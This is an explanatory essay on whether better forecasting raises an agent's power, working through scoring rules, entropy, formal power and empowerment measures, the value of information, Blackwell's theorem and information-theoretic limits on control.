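# Does Better Prediction Give an Agent More Power?

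## What do prediction, intelligence and power mean in this question?

Decision theory, information theory and the theory of agency all deal with how an agent's knowledge of the future affects what it can achieve. In these fields, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Intuitively, an agent with better foresight should get more of what it wants. A farmer who knows the date of the first frost loses fewer crops, and a trader who knows next week's prices buys the right shares. The argument seems the same whatever they plan to do with the money. Some writers go further and treat foresight as the core of intelligence, and intelligence as the main source of power. Sceptics point to weather that nobody can forecast a month ahead and to rivals who change their plans when they suspect someone has guessed them. Part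 of the disagreement is about the words, since "prediction" and "power" each cover several things, and an agent can have one of these without the others.

### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a probability distribution over future states. It assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. "Rain tomorrow, 80 percent" is a forecast over two outcomes. A dry day does not refute it, so people who study forecasting judge long runs of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives probability *p* happen in a proportion *p* of cases. For example, it would rain on eight in ten of the days for which she said 80 percent.

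Calibration alone is cheap. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who says 50 percent every morning has perfect calibration and tells the townspeople nothing new. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, separates her from a forecaster with real knowledge. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all $N$ forecasts:

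$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a colleague sorts the days into two equal groups, says 80 percent for one and 20 percent for the other, and has those frequencies right. He scores 0.16. If he sorted the days just as well but rounded his forecasts to 100 and 0 percent, he would score 0.20 because he would be overstating his certainty.

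All of these are forecasts of the weather as things stand. An agent choosing between actions also needs to forecast what would happen if it took each one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay on how to quantify goal-directed behaviour, uses one default distribution over outcomes if the agent does nothing and a separate distribution for each action. Skill at one kind of forecast does not guarantee skill at the other. Someone who forecasts rain well from a barometer may still wrongly believe that pushing the needle up will bring sunshine. The default forecast is enough for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because umbrellas do not affect the rain and everyone knows what they do. But an engineer deciding whether to open a sluice gate has to know what the water level would be with the gate open and with it shut.

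### Uncertainty in bits

Several of the arguments about prediction and control use a common unit, the bit. The entropy of a random variable $X$ is its uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is less uncertain, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

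Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend peeks at a fair coin and reports the face correctly nine times in ten. The report reduces uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. The forecasts of 80 and 20 percent carry about 0.28 bits a day about the rain. So do the rounded forecasts of 100 and 0, because a listener who knows the forecaster's record can translate them back. Mutual information measures how much a listener can learn from a signal, while the Brier score also depends on whether the forecaster states the probabilities correctly.

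### Four meanings of power

The most familiar meaning of power is resources, such as money, land, energy and allies. Resources are easy to count, and one agent can take them from another. But they matter because of what they let their holder do, and money is of little use to someone locked in a cell. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the same two observations, that money helps with many goals and physical restraint hinders most. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Power in this sense is instrumental, meaning that it helps its holder pursue almost any goal.

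Their formal measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, applies to a Markov decision process. That is a model of the world with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities that a given action leads from one state to another. A reward function attaches a number to each state and stands for a goal. For a reward function $R$, the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent starting in state $s$ can expect to collect, where a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. POWER is an average over many reward functions from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

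$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent in a dead end gets a single draw, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. The result depends on the choice of distribution. If the only goal considered is to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

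The definition assumes that the agent already follows the best policy for every goal, so better prediction cannot raise its POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader of their paper buy the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery. To fix this, they replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about.

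They illustrate it with a small world that has five end states. Ordinary moves lead to three of them, and each of the other two can be reached only through one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. An agent that knows nothing about the world acts at random and gets, on average, the value of one draw from the reward distribution. Once it has learned the ordinary moves, it gets the best of three draws, and if it also learns the two hidden actions, it gets the best of five. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the averages are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6. The world and the possible actions stay the same, so the whole gain comes from knowing what each action would lead to. The two hidden actions are far harder to learn than the ordinary moves, and learning them adds only a third as much to the average reward.

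Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a paper of 2005, leave goals out altogether. They treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends through the world and its later sensor readings as the message that comes back. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the actions can carry into the readings. For a sequence of $n$ actions $A^n_t$ and the sensor state $S_{t+n}$ that follows,

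$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a^n_t)} I(A^n_t;S_{t+n})$$

where $I$ is mutual information and the maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions. An agent whose actions make no difference that it can sense has zero empowerment. One that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable states has 3 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the idea, motivate it with a corkscrew: most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. The price of leaving out goals is that useless control counts too. Klyubin and colleagues give the case of an agent that lives in the dark and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. The flash adds to its empowerment whether or not it is good for anything.

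Knowledge affects this measure indirectly. Klyubin and colleagues note that knowing the state of the surroundings may increase how much an agent's actions can convey. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which a poor model of the world will distort. Turner and colleagues object that the original formula covers only the endpoint, so two worlds with the same reachable endpoints get the same score even if in one of them the agent can also independently choose what happens along the way. They concede that a version covering whole trajectories might fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses such a version, in which the agent also observes the world as it acts. Even in this version, the number of possible moves limits the score. For example, ten steps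 with four possible moves at each allow at most 20 bits.

POWER and empowerment both concern what an agent could do. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed measuring what it has done. His measure is the negative base-two logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the actual one. An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possibilities therefore counts as 10 bits of optimization. Because some outcomes are likelier than others, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* weights them by the default distribution. Ten bits then means that an outcome at least this good had one chance in 1,024 of happening anyway.

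A single outcome cannot distinguish skill from luck, since someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery scores about 20 bits. Averaging the score over every outcome an action might have led to corrects for luck. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises a harder objection by imagining two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the scores are vastly different. Much of the score can therefore come from an agent's surroundings, including its wealth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the same objection, pointing out that rich and powerful people also reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he reserves the word "intelligence" for optimization that is efficient and works across domains, and does not equate it with raw bits in any one domain.

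### Where prediction sits in intelligence

The best-known formal account of intelligence also starts from achievement. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boil down many informal definitions to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure for an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it only performs well in one fairly complex environment.

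Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for prediction, so forecasting raises an agent's score only when it brings reward, as it often does. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, guessing one head wins 32 percent of rounds and guessing two wins 64 percent, so a player who works out the bias and switches to two doubles her winnings. But they also describe a world that is too complex for the agent to predict and gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so better prediction would gain it nothing there.

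How often prediction helps an agent therefore depends on which worlds we count and how much weight we give each one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to success in decisions but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for giving simpler worlds more weight. Their reason is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

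In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel grants that smarter people tend to predict better and that many intelligent acts come down to predicting the future. But he finds it presumptuous to extend this to minds far beyond the human level, which might not even experience time as a linear flow, a possibility he acknowledges is speculative. He also quotes a stronger objection from Matt Mahoney, that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a single brain in knowledge and computing power, yet it is hard to see prediction at the root of what they do. Evolution, at least, does seem to produce eyes and wings without forecasting anything. Some forms of control also need no foresight. A household thermostat keeps a room at 20°C by reacting to the temperature, without forecasting the weather or how many guests will come.

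Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares split intelligence into predicting and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that two excellent predictors will tend to agree, because they are forecasting the same reality, while two excellent steerers may steer toward very different outcomes. On this division, good forecasts don't favor any particular goal, which makes it plausible that they help an agent whatever it wants.

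Steering can also make an outcome predictable when the individual steps are not. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows the friend wants to go there and trusts him to find the way.

### Three versions of the claim

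The weakest version of the claim is that, whatever its goal, an agent with a better forecast can expect to do at least as well as it would with a worse one. It may still do worse in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes one after another and hands over each note if the player answers "yes", but shoots anyone who answers "yes" to the thirteenth. A player who notices that "yes" keeps earning money will say it again at the thirteenth note and die, while a player who misses the pattern may survive. Such cases are compatible with the claim, which is about the average outcome across the possibilities the agent had reason to expect.

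A bolder version of the claim is that the better forecaster does strictly better across most goals and most environments. Turner and colleagues' agent, which gains as it learns the moves, is an example, and a world that gives everyone the same reward is an exception. For this version, the size of the gain matters as well as its sign, and decision theorists measure it as the value of information.

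The strongest version is that prediction helps so much that a superior predictor comes to dominate. This requires three more premises: small gains must compound over many decisions, as they do in John Kelly's mathematics of the growth rate of a gambler's capital; those gains must survive events that nobody foresaw; and rivals must fail to catch up, copy the forecasts or make themselves hard to predict. Power is also relative in this version, which it need not be in the other two. An agent can gain options without anyone else losing any, but it can increase its share of a fixed stock of resources only at the expense of others. Turner and colleagues leave open when, or whether, agents that seek POWER tend to take it from other agents.

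## When does a better forecast improve a decision?

A farmer has to plant before she knows whether the season will be wet or dry, and the two are equally likely. One crop needs rain and another needs dry weather. Each yields 10 units in the right weather and 4 in the wrong. A third, hardy crop yields 8 in both. Without a forecast she should plant the hardy crop, because each of the others averages only 7.

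Suppose she hears a forecast of "wet" or "dry" that is right with probability $q$. If she plants the crop that suits the predicted weather, she expects $10q+4(1-q)=4+6q$ units, which is more than 8 only when $q$ exceeds 2/3. A forecast that is right six times in ten is more accurate than a coin flip, but it gains her nothing because she should plant the hardy crop whatever the forecast. At $q=0.9$ she expects 9.4 units, a gain of 1.4, and a perfect forecast gains her 2.

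Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, which is the expected utility of deciding after a signal minus that of deciding before it. In 1966, the decision analyst Ronald Howard treated it as a price. If the farmer cares only about her average harvest, she should pay at most 1.4 units for the forecast that is right nine times in ten.

### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

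None of the farmer's gains is negative, and the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the same holds for a very wide class of decisions. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the proof to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A gambler is considering a bet on a horse named Eclipse. He gives it one probability of winning if he knows only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another if he knows much more about the race. Each probability is correct given the evidence behind it, and Ayer wanted to know why the gambler should prefer to bet using the probability based on more evidence.

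Good's answer is that acting on more evidence has a higher expected utility. Let $P(H_i)$ be the agent's probability for state $i$ of the world, and let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ in that state. If she decides straight away, she has to choose one act for all cases, and she expects

$$\max_j\sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

If she first makes an observation with possible results $E_k$, she can choose a different act after each result. Before she looks, she expects

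$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j\sum_i P(H_i\mid E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

The second quantity is at least as large as the first. Suppose she makes the observation, ignores it, and takes the act that looked best beforehand. Her expected utility then equals the first quantity, because her later probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, average to her original ones. If she instead takes the best act after each result, her expected utility given that result is at least as high. The gain is zero when one act is best whatever the result, as for the farmer with the weak forecast, and positive otherwise.

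Frank Ramsey had proved this before Good, in a note called *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* that was not published until long after his death in 1930. The Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published related arguments in 1931. As Torsell reconstructs them, she distinguished what an agent expects to gain from what the agent actually gains. A bettor with more evidence always expects, by her own probabilities, to win at least as much as she would with less. To show that the bettor actually would, Hosiasson had to assume that the bettor's probabilities match the frequencies of the events.

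Good's theorem guarantees an improvement only by the agent's own estimate, which can be wrong. Suppose the farmer believes a forecast is right 90 percent of the time when it is right only 60 percent of the time. She expects 9.4 units but harvests 7.6 on average, less than the hardy crop would have given her. For her actual harvest to improve, she needs to know how reliable the forecast is.

### The first small improvements may be worth nothing

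The value of the farmer's forecast does not rise in step with its accuracy. Here it is at several levels of accuracy, with the information that the forecast carries in bits:

| Chance the forecast is right | Information (bits) | Expected harvest | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.08 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

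The first 0.08 bits gain her nothing, the next 0.2 bits gain her 0.8 units, and the last 0.47 bits gain her only 0.6.

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under conditions that look fairly mild, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. As *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains, free information never has negative value, so if its value starts out flat and the information is of any use at all, returns must increase over some range.

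Across many farmers with different thresholds, the flat stretch is shorter, but the forecast's value still rises slowly at first. Suppose the hardy crop's yield varies uniformly across farms from 7 to 10 units. The average value of the forecast is then $(6q-3)^2/6$, which is 0.06 units at 60 percent accuracy and 0.24 at 70 percent. Doubling the forecast's advantage over a coin flip, from 10 to 20 percentage points, therefore quadruples its value.

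There are exceptions. Without the hardy crop, the farmer would expect 7 units from either of the other two, so even the slightest hint about the weather would decide her choice and gain her something. Small amounts of information are therefore worth most to people who are undecided. In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2000) point out that the original result assumes finite numbers of states and signals, and they give conditions under which it holds more generally. The conclusion also depends on how one measures the amount of information. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) finds that information has diminishing returns everywhere on one natural measure but almost never on another.

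Equal improvements in forecasting can have very unequal effects on an agent's power. A poor forecaster who improves slightly may keep making the same choices, especially if there is a good safe option.

### Forecasts that are better for every decision

The farmer can rank her forecasts because she is making only one decision. To connect forecasting with power, we need to know when one forecast is better than another for every decision.

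Statisticians call any source of signals about an unknown state an experiment. One experiment is more informative than another if it gives at least as high an expected payoff in every decision problem. There are infinitely many decision problems to check, but David Blackwell found a criterion that doesn't refer to decisions. The second experiment must be a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could produce its signals by randomly scrambling the first experiment's signals. Earlier work had shown that the two criteria agree for experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that removes this restriction.

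One half of the theorem is easy to see. Suppose the farmer takes the forecast that is right 90 percent of the time and reverses it at random one time in five. The scrambled forecast is right with probability $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. Since she can make this forecast from the one she has, she never needs to do worse, in any decision, than someone who has only a forecast that is right 74 percent of the time. The other half, which is harder to prove, is that if no amount of scrambling turns the first forecast into the second, the second is worth more for some decision.

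That happens often, and a better score does not rule it out. For example, suppose two forecasters predict rain in a place where half the days are wet. Forecaster A always gives a probability of 0.8 or 0.2. Forecaster B knows the answer on a fifth of days, when he says 0 or 1, and says 0.5 on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their forecasts are available to the farmer and to a gambler, who can bet on rain, bet on a dry day, or not bet. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong bet loses 9.

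| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Information per forecast (bits) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Value to the farmer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value to the gambler | 0 | 0.2 |

The farmer should use A's forecasts. They are no use to the gambler, because he needs to be more than 90 percent sure before he bets and they never make him that sure. This is true even though A has a better Brier score than B and provides more information. B's forecasts are certain on one day in five, and the gambler wins 1 on each of those days, so they are worth an average of 0.2 a day to him.

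For questions with two possible answers, Blackwell showed that the ordering depends on two kinds of error, here false alarms and missed rain. If no false alarms are acceptable, B catches 20 percent of the wet days and A catches none. If false alarms on 20 percent of the dry days are acceptable, A catches 80 percent of the wet days and B only 40 percent. Neither forecaster is better at every false-alarm rate, so neither set of forecasts is a garbling of the other.

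The Brier score can rank them anyway because it amounts to an average over decisions. Consider a choice that is worth making only if the probability of rain is above some threshold $c$. Acting on a dry day costs $c$, and failing to act on a wet day costs $1-c$. If a forecaster says $p$ and the day turns out dry, the agent has acted wrongly for every threshold below $p$. Adding up the costs over evenly spread thresholds, and doubling them, gives

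$$\int_0^p 2c\,dc=p^2$$

which is the Brier score of that forecast. The same calculation for a wet day gives $(1-p)^2$. A serves people better when their thresholds lie between 25 and 75 percent, and B serves them better when their thresholds lie outside that range. A gets the better score because her advantage in the middle is larger than B's at the extremes. But someone who makes only long-odds decisions should pay no attention to it.

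### From every decision to power

Blackwell's theorem covers every decision problem, and POWER averages over many goals. Together, they suggest that a forecast that is better in Blackwell's sense gives an agent at least as much instrumental power, and possibly more. Turner and colleagues do not draw this inference, and it requires changing their definition of POWER so that the agent can follow only the best policy its information allows, as in their lottery example.

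With that change the argument is short. Fix a goal, represented by a reward function $R$, and let $V_R$ be the most that the agent can expect to achieve with a given signal. By Blackwell's theorem, $V_R$ is at least as high with the better signal as with a garbled version of it. This is true for each goal separately, so it is also true on average over any distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of goals:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R(\text{better signal})\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R(\text{garbled signal})\right]$$

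Suppose an agent is at a fork where two roads lead to different places. Each place has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows both rewards but not which road goes where. If it picks a road blindly, it gets 1/2 on average. With a perfect map, it always reaches the better place and gets 2/3 on average. With a signpost that is right with probability $q$, it reaches the better place with probability $q$ and gets $(1+q)/3$ on average, which is about 0.63 at $q=0.9$. The signpost helps whichever place the agent prefers, unless the two rewards are equal.

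The inference assumes that the agent maximises expected reward, has accurate probabilities, and knows what each action does in each state. It also assumes that the signal is free, arrives in time, and leaves the rest of the world unchanged, and that no other agent reacts to it. This last assumption limits the result to an agent facing nature alone, because in a game, having better information can hurt an agent if the other players know about it.

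Even when all of this holds, the gain may be zero or very small. It is positive only if the better signal leads to a better choice for some of the goals in the distribution. The gain is also limited. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the average reward of the best state in the world, and an agent with few options will fall well short of that limit however much it knows. When neither of two forecasts is a garbling of the other, which one gives the agent more power depends on its possible goals. Forecaster A does if most of those goals involve decisions like the farmer's, and Forecaster B does if most involve long-odds bets.

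### Costs of knowing

Good's theorem assumes that observations are free. If the farmer pays 1.5 units for the forecast that is right nine times in ten, she expects 7.9, less than she would get by planting the hardy crop without it. A forecast that arrives after planting is worthless to her even if it is perfect. Wheeler describes Bayesian lore that every apparent exception to the theorem involves a hidden cost of learning like these, which the agent only has to weigh against the benefit.

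Free information can still leave someone worse off, as when a person halfway through a detective novel hears the ending. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. One presupposition is that the same acts have the same utilities whether or not the agent has learned anything. The novel violates this condition because reading it is worth less to someone who knows who did it.

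### Other ways of making decisions

The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which requires her to obey the independence condition. If she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it when each is part of a larger gamble that is otherwise the same.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that anyone who breaks this condition will sometimes turn down free information. Suppose a woman prefers \$3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of \$4,000. She then enters a raffle that gives her a one-in-four chance of receiving whichever option she chose beforehand, and otherwise nothing. She is now choosing between a 25 percent chance of \$3,000 and a 20 percent chance of \$4,000, and she prefers the \$4,000. Expected utility does not allow this reversal, because the raffle divides the chance of winning by four for both options.

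Someone offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether she has won the raffle. She knows that if she has won, she will take the certain \$3,000. Hearing the news would therefore leave her with the 25 percent chance of \$3,000, which she likes less, so she declines. Her average payoff is also higher without the news, \$800 against \$750.

Wakker takes this as an argument for independence, since he thinks a good theory of rational choice should never make free information unwelcome. Others conclude that if her preferences are reasonable, so is her refusal. The mathematics does not settle which view of rationality is right. However, Schlee, in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, proves that perfect information never has negative value for an agent who satisfies a weak dominance condition. If the woman could also learn whether the \$4,000 ticket would pay, she would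 take it if it would and take the \$3,000 if it would not. She would keep her 20 percent chance of \$4,000 and gain a 5 percent chance of \$3,000. According to *Informativeness of Experiments for min max and max min Decision Rules* (2011), Blackwell's ordering also holds for agents who judge options by their worst cases, and who are therefore far more cautious than expected utility allows.

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, attributes the problem to misleading evidence, such as the one forecast in ten that leads the farmer to plant the wrong crop. For someone who maximises expected utility, the gains from evidence that points the right way always make up for this risk. Buchak argues that in some situations they do not, and that it can then be rational to decide without gathering more evidence.

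### Forecasts that leave out what an action causes

Good's proof starts from a table of utilities $u_{ij}$, one for each act in each state. The agent needs this table before any forecast can help her. The farmer has it, because she knows how each crop does in the rain and that planting does not change the weather.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate the two kinds of knowledge by comparing the decision to carry an umbrella with the decision to pay for a rain dance in a drought. Let $X_0$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome (here, rain) and $\pi$ the payoff. The effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is

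$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0}=\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)+\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the direct benefit of the action, which depends on how much it rains, so estimating it requires a forecast. The second term contains the effect of the action on the rain, and estimating that requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for the umbrella, so a forecast is enough. A rain dance has no benefit except through the rain, so the first term is zero, and a forecast of the weather as things stand does not help in deciding whether to dance.

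Many practical decisions are closer to the umbrella decision. Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements for patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it makes sense only for patients who live long enough to benefit. Of 98,090 patients who had one in 2010, 4.2 percent died between one and twelve months afterwards. The researchers trained a statistical model on earlier insurance claims from two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, about 24 percent died in that period. In a simulation, the researchers gave those patients' operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk instead. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have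 lived.

The calculation works because the researchers kept causal questions out of it. They took the benefits of the operation from existing medical knowledge and left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. A forecast of those deaths would have combined how ill the patients were with how dangerous the operation was.

Improving a forecast can even make it a worse guide to causes. Suppose a statistician estimates the effect of one variable as 1, give or take 0.001, and the effect of a second as 4, give or take 10. As Kleinberg and colleagues explain, she may predict better by shrinking the second estimate towards zero, because it is mostly noise. But a near-zero estimate would not mean that changing the second variable has little effect. More data of the same kind may not fix this, just as fifty more years of barometer readings would not show whether pushing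 the needle changes the weather.

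## How does information limit an agent's control over the world?

The value of a forecast depends on what its user can win or lose, which is why the farmer and the gambler ranked the same two forecasters differently. Control theorists can also measure an agent's influence without considering payoffs, by how much uncertainty the agent removes from the world. A helmsman who holds a steady course in a shifting wind reduces the entropy of the ship's heading, because he narrows many possible headings to one. He can do this only by checking the compass repeatedly. Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much control such information can provide in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000).

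### One bit of control for one bit of information

In their model, the world starts in some state $X$, the agent takes an action $A$, and the world moves to a final state $X'$ with probabilities that depend on both. A policy is a rule for choosing the action. Under a blind policy the action carries no information about $X$, because the agent does the same thing every time or chooses at random. Under a sighted policy the action can depend on $X$. Touchette and Lloyd measure control by the fall in entropy, $\Delta H=H(X)-H(X')$, and prove that for any sighted policy

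$$\Delta H_{\text{sighted}}\ \le\ \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}+I(X;A)$$

The first term on the right is the largest fall that any blind policy could achieve, and the second is the mutual information between the initial state and the action.

Suppose a lamp in a closed room is on or off with equal probability, and an agent can flip its switch or leave it alone. If she can't see the lamp, it remains equally likely to be on or off whatever she does, so she removes no entropy. If she can see it, she can flip the switch only when the lamp is on, so that it always ends up off. Her action then carries 1 bit of information about the lamp's initial state, and she removes 1 bit of entropy. If she acts on a glimpse that is right nine times in ten, the lamp ends up off nine times in ten. The entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, and the reduction of 0.53 bits equals the information the glimpse gives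 her about the initial state.

An agent can remove some uncertainty without having any information. If the room also has a master switch that turns the lamp off whatever its state, a blind agent can use it to remove the whole bit of uncertainty, and seeing the lamp would not help. The blind term in the inequality accounts for such actions.

### Why the bound holds

The proof is short. Take all the occasions on which a sighted agent chooses some particular action $a$. On these occasions she does just what a blind agent who always chooses $a$ would do. The only difference is in the initial states, which follow the distribution $p(x\mid a)$ instead of $p(x)$. So the fall in entropy within this group of occasions can't exceed the blind maximum:

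$$H(X\mid A=a)-H(X'\mid A=a)\ \le\ \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$$

Averaging over all the actions she uses gives

$$H(X'\mid A)\ \ge\ H(X\mid A)-\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$$

where $H(X\mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once we know the action. Someone who does not know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so $H(X')\ge H(X'\mid A)$. Combining the two inequalities,

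$$H(X)-H(X')\ \le\ \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}+\left[H(X)-H(X\mid A)\right]$$

and the bracket is the mutual information.

The blind maximum ranges over all possible initial distributions, not only the one the sighted agent faces. Touchette and Lloyd define it this way in their longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, because the distributions $p(x\mid a)$ in the proof can differ from $p(x)$.

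The inequality fails if we compare blind and sighted agents on the same initial distribution. *Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, shows this with a guessing game. A computer picks a string of five bits and the agent enters a guess. If the guess is right, the final state is 00000, and if it is wrong, the final state is a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability, so that the initial entropy is 1 bit. A sighted agent always guesses right and removes that bit. A blind agent guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits, so 1 bit of information makes a difference of 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because a blind agent who started from a known string would guess right every time and add no entropy, which puts the blind maximum at zero. "One bit for one bit" therefore compares the sighted agent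 with a baseline that may be far better than anything a blind agent could achieve from the actual starting distribution.

### Information that brings no control

The theorem gives an upper limit on an agent's control, and an agent can fall short of it. For example, someone who sees the computer's string but always enters a different one has no control, despite having all the information.

Agents can also waste information by trusting it too much. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that corrects an error using a noisy measurement. Suppose a boat is off course by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 km, and the pilot's position reading has an independent error with the same distribution. The reading carries half a bit of information. If the pilot steers back by the full amount of the reading, the boat ends up off course by the error in the reading, which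 also has a standard deviation of 1 km, so she gains nothing. If she steers back by half the reading, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 km and the entropy falls by half a bit, the most the theorem allows. As with the farmer, she gets the full benefit only if she knows how reliable her information is.

Even perfect information about the starting state doesn't protect against disturbances that come after the action. If a stranger later flips the lamp's switch one time in ten, the lamp's final state has 0.47 bits of entropy, however accurately the agent observed its starting state. Touchette and Lloyd call this leftover uncertainty the control loss and prove that it never exceeds the entropy of the noise. In a chaotic system, where small differences grow by themselves, a controller must keep receiving information to hold the state in place.

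### A short password and a long message

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agency, asked how many bits of optimization an agent can unlock by observing one bit. He first conjectured that the answer was one. To make the question precise, he gives the agent a long random string of bits as its goal and lets its actions depend on both the goal and what it observes. The agent's control is the largest amount of information that the outcome can carry about the goal. This measure is similar to empowerment, except that the agent can respond to what it sees. With the lamp, the goal might be "on" or "off". A blind agent cannot make the lamp match the goal, so it has 0 bits of control, while a sighted agent has 1 bit.

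Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs only zeros. A sender who has to guess the password guesses correctly about one time in $10^{15}$, so on average the output carries about a billionth of a bit of information about her goal. If she has seen the password, she controls all million bits, so observing 50 bits lets her control about a million more.

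Each bit of the password that she observes halves the number of possibilities left and doubles her chance of getting through. Her control therefore roughly doubles with each bit:

| Password bits known | Chance of getting through | Control over the output (bits, roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 0.000000001 |
| 30 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 40 | 1 in a thousand | 1,000 |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
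| 50 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

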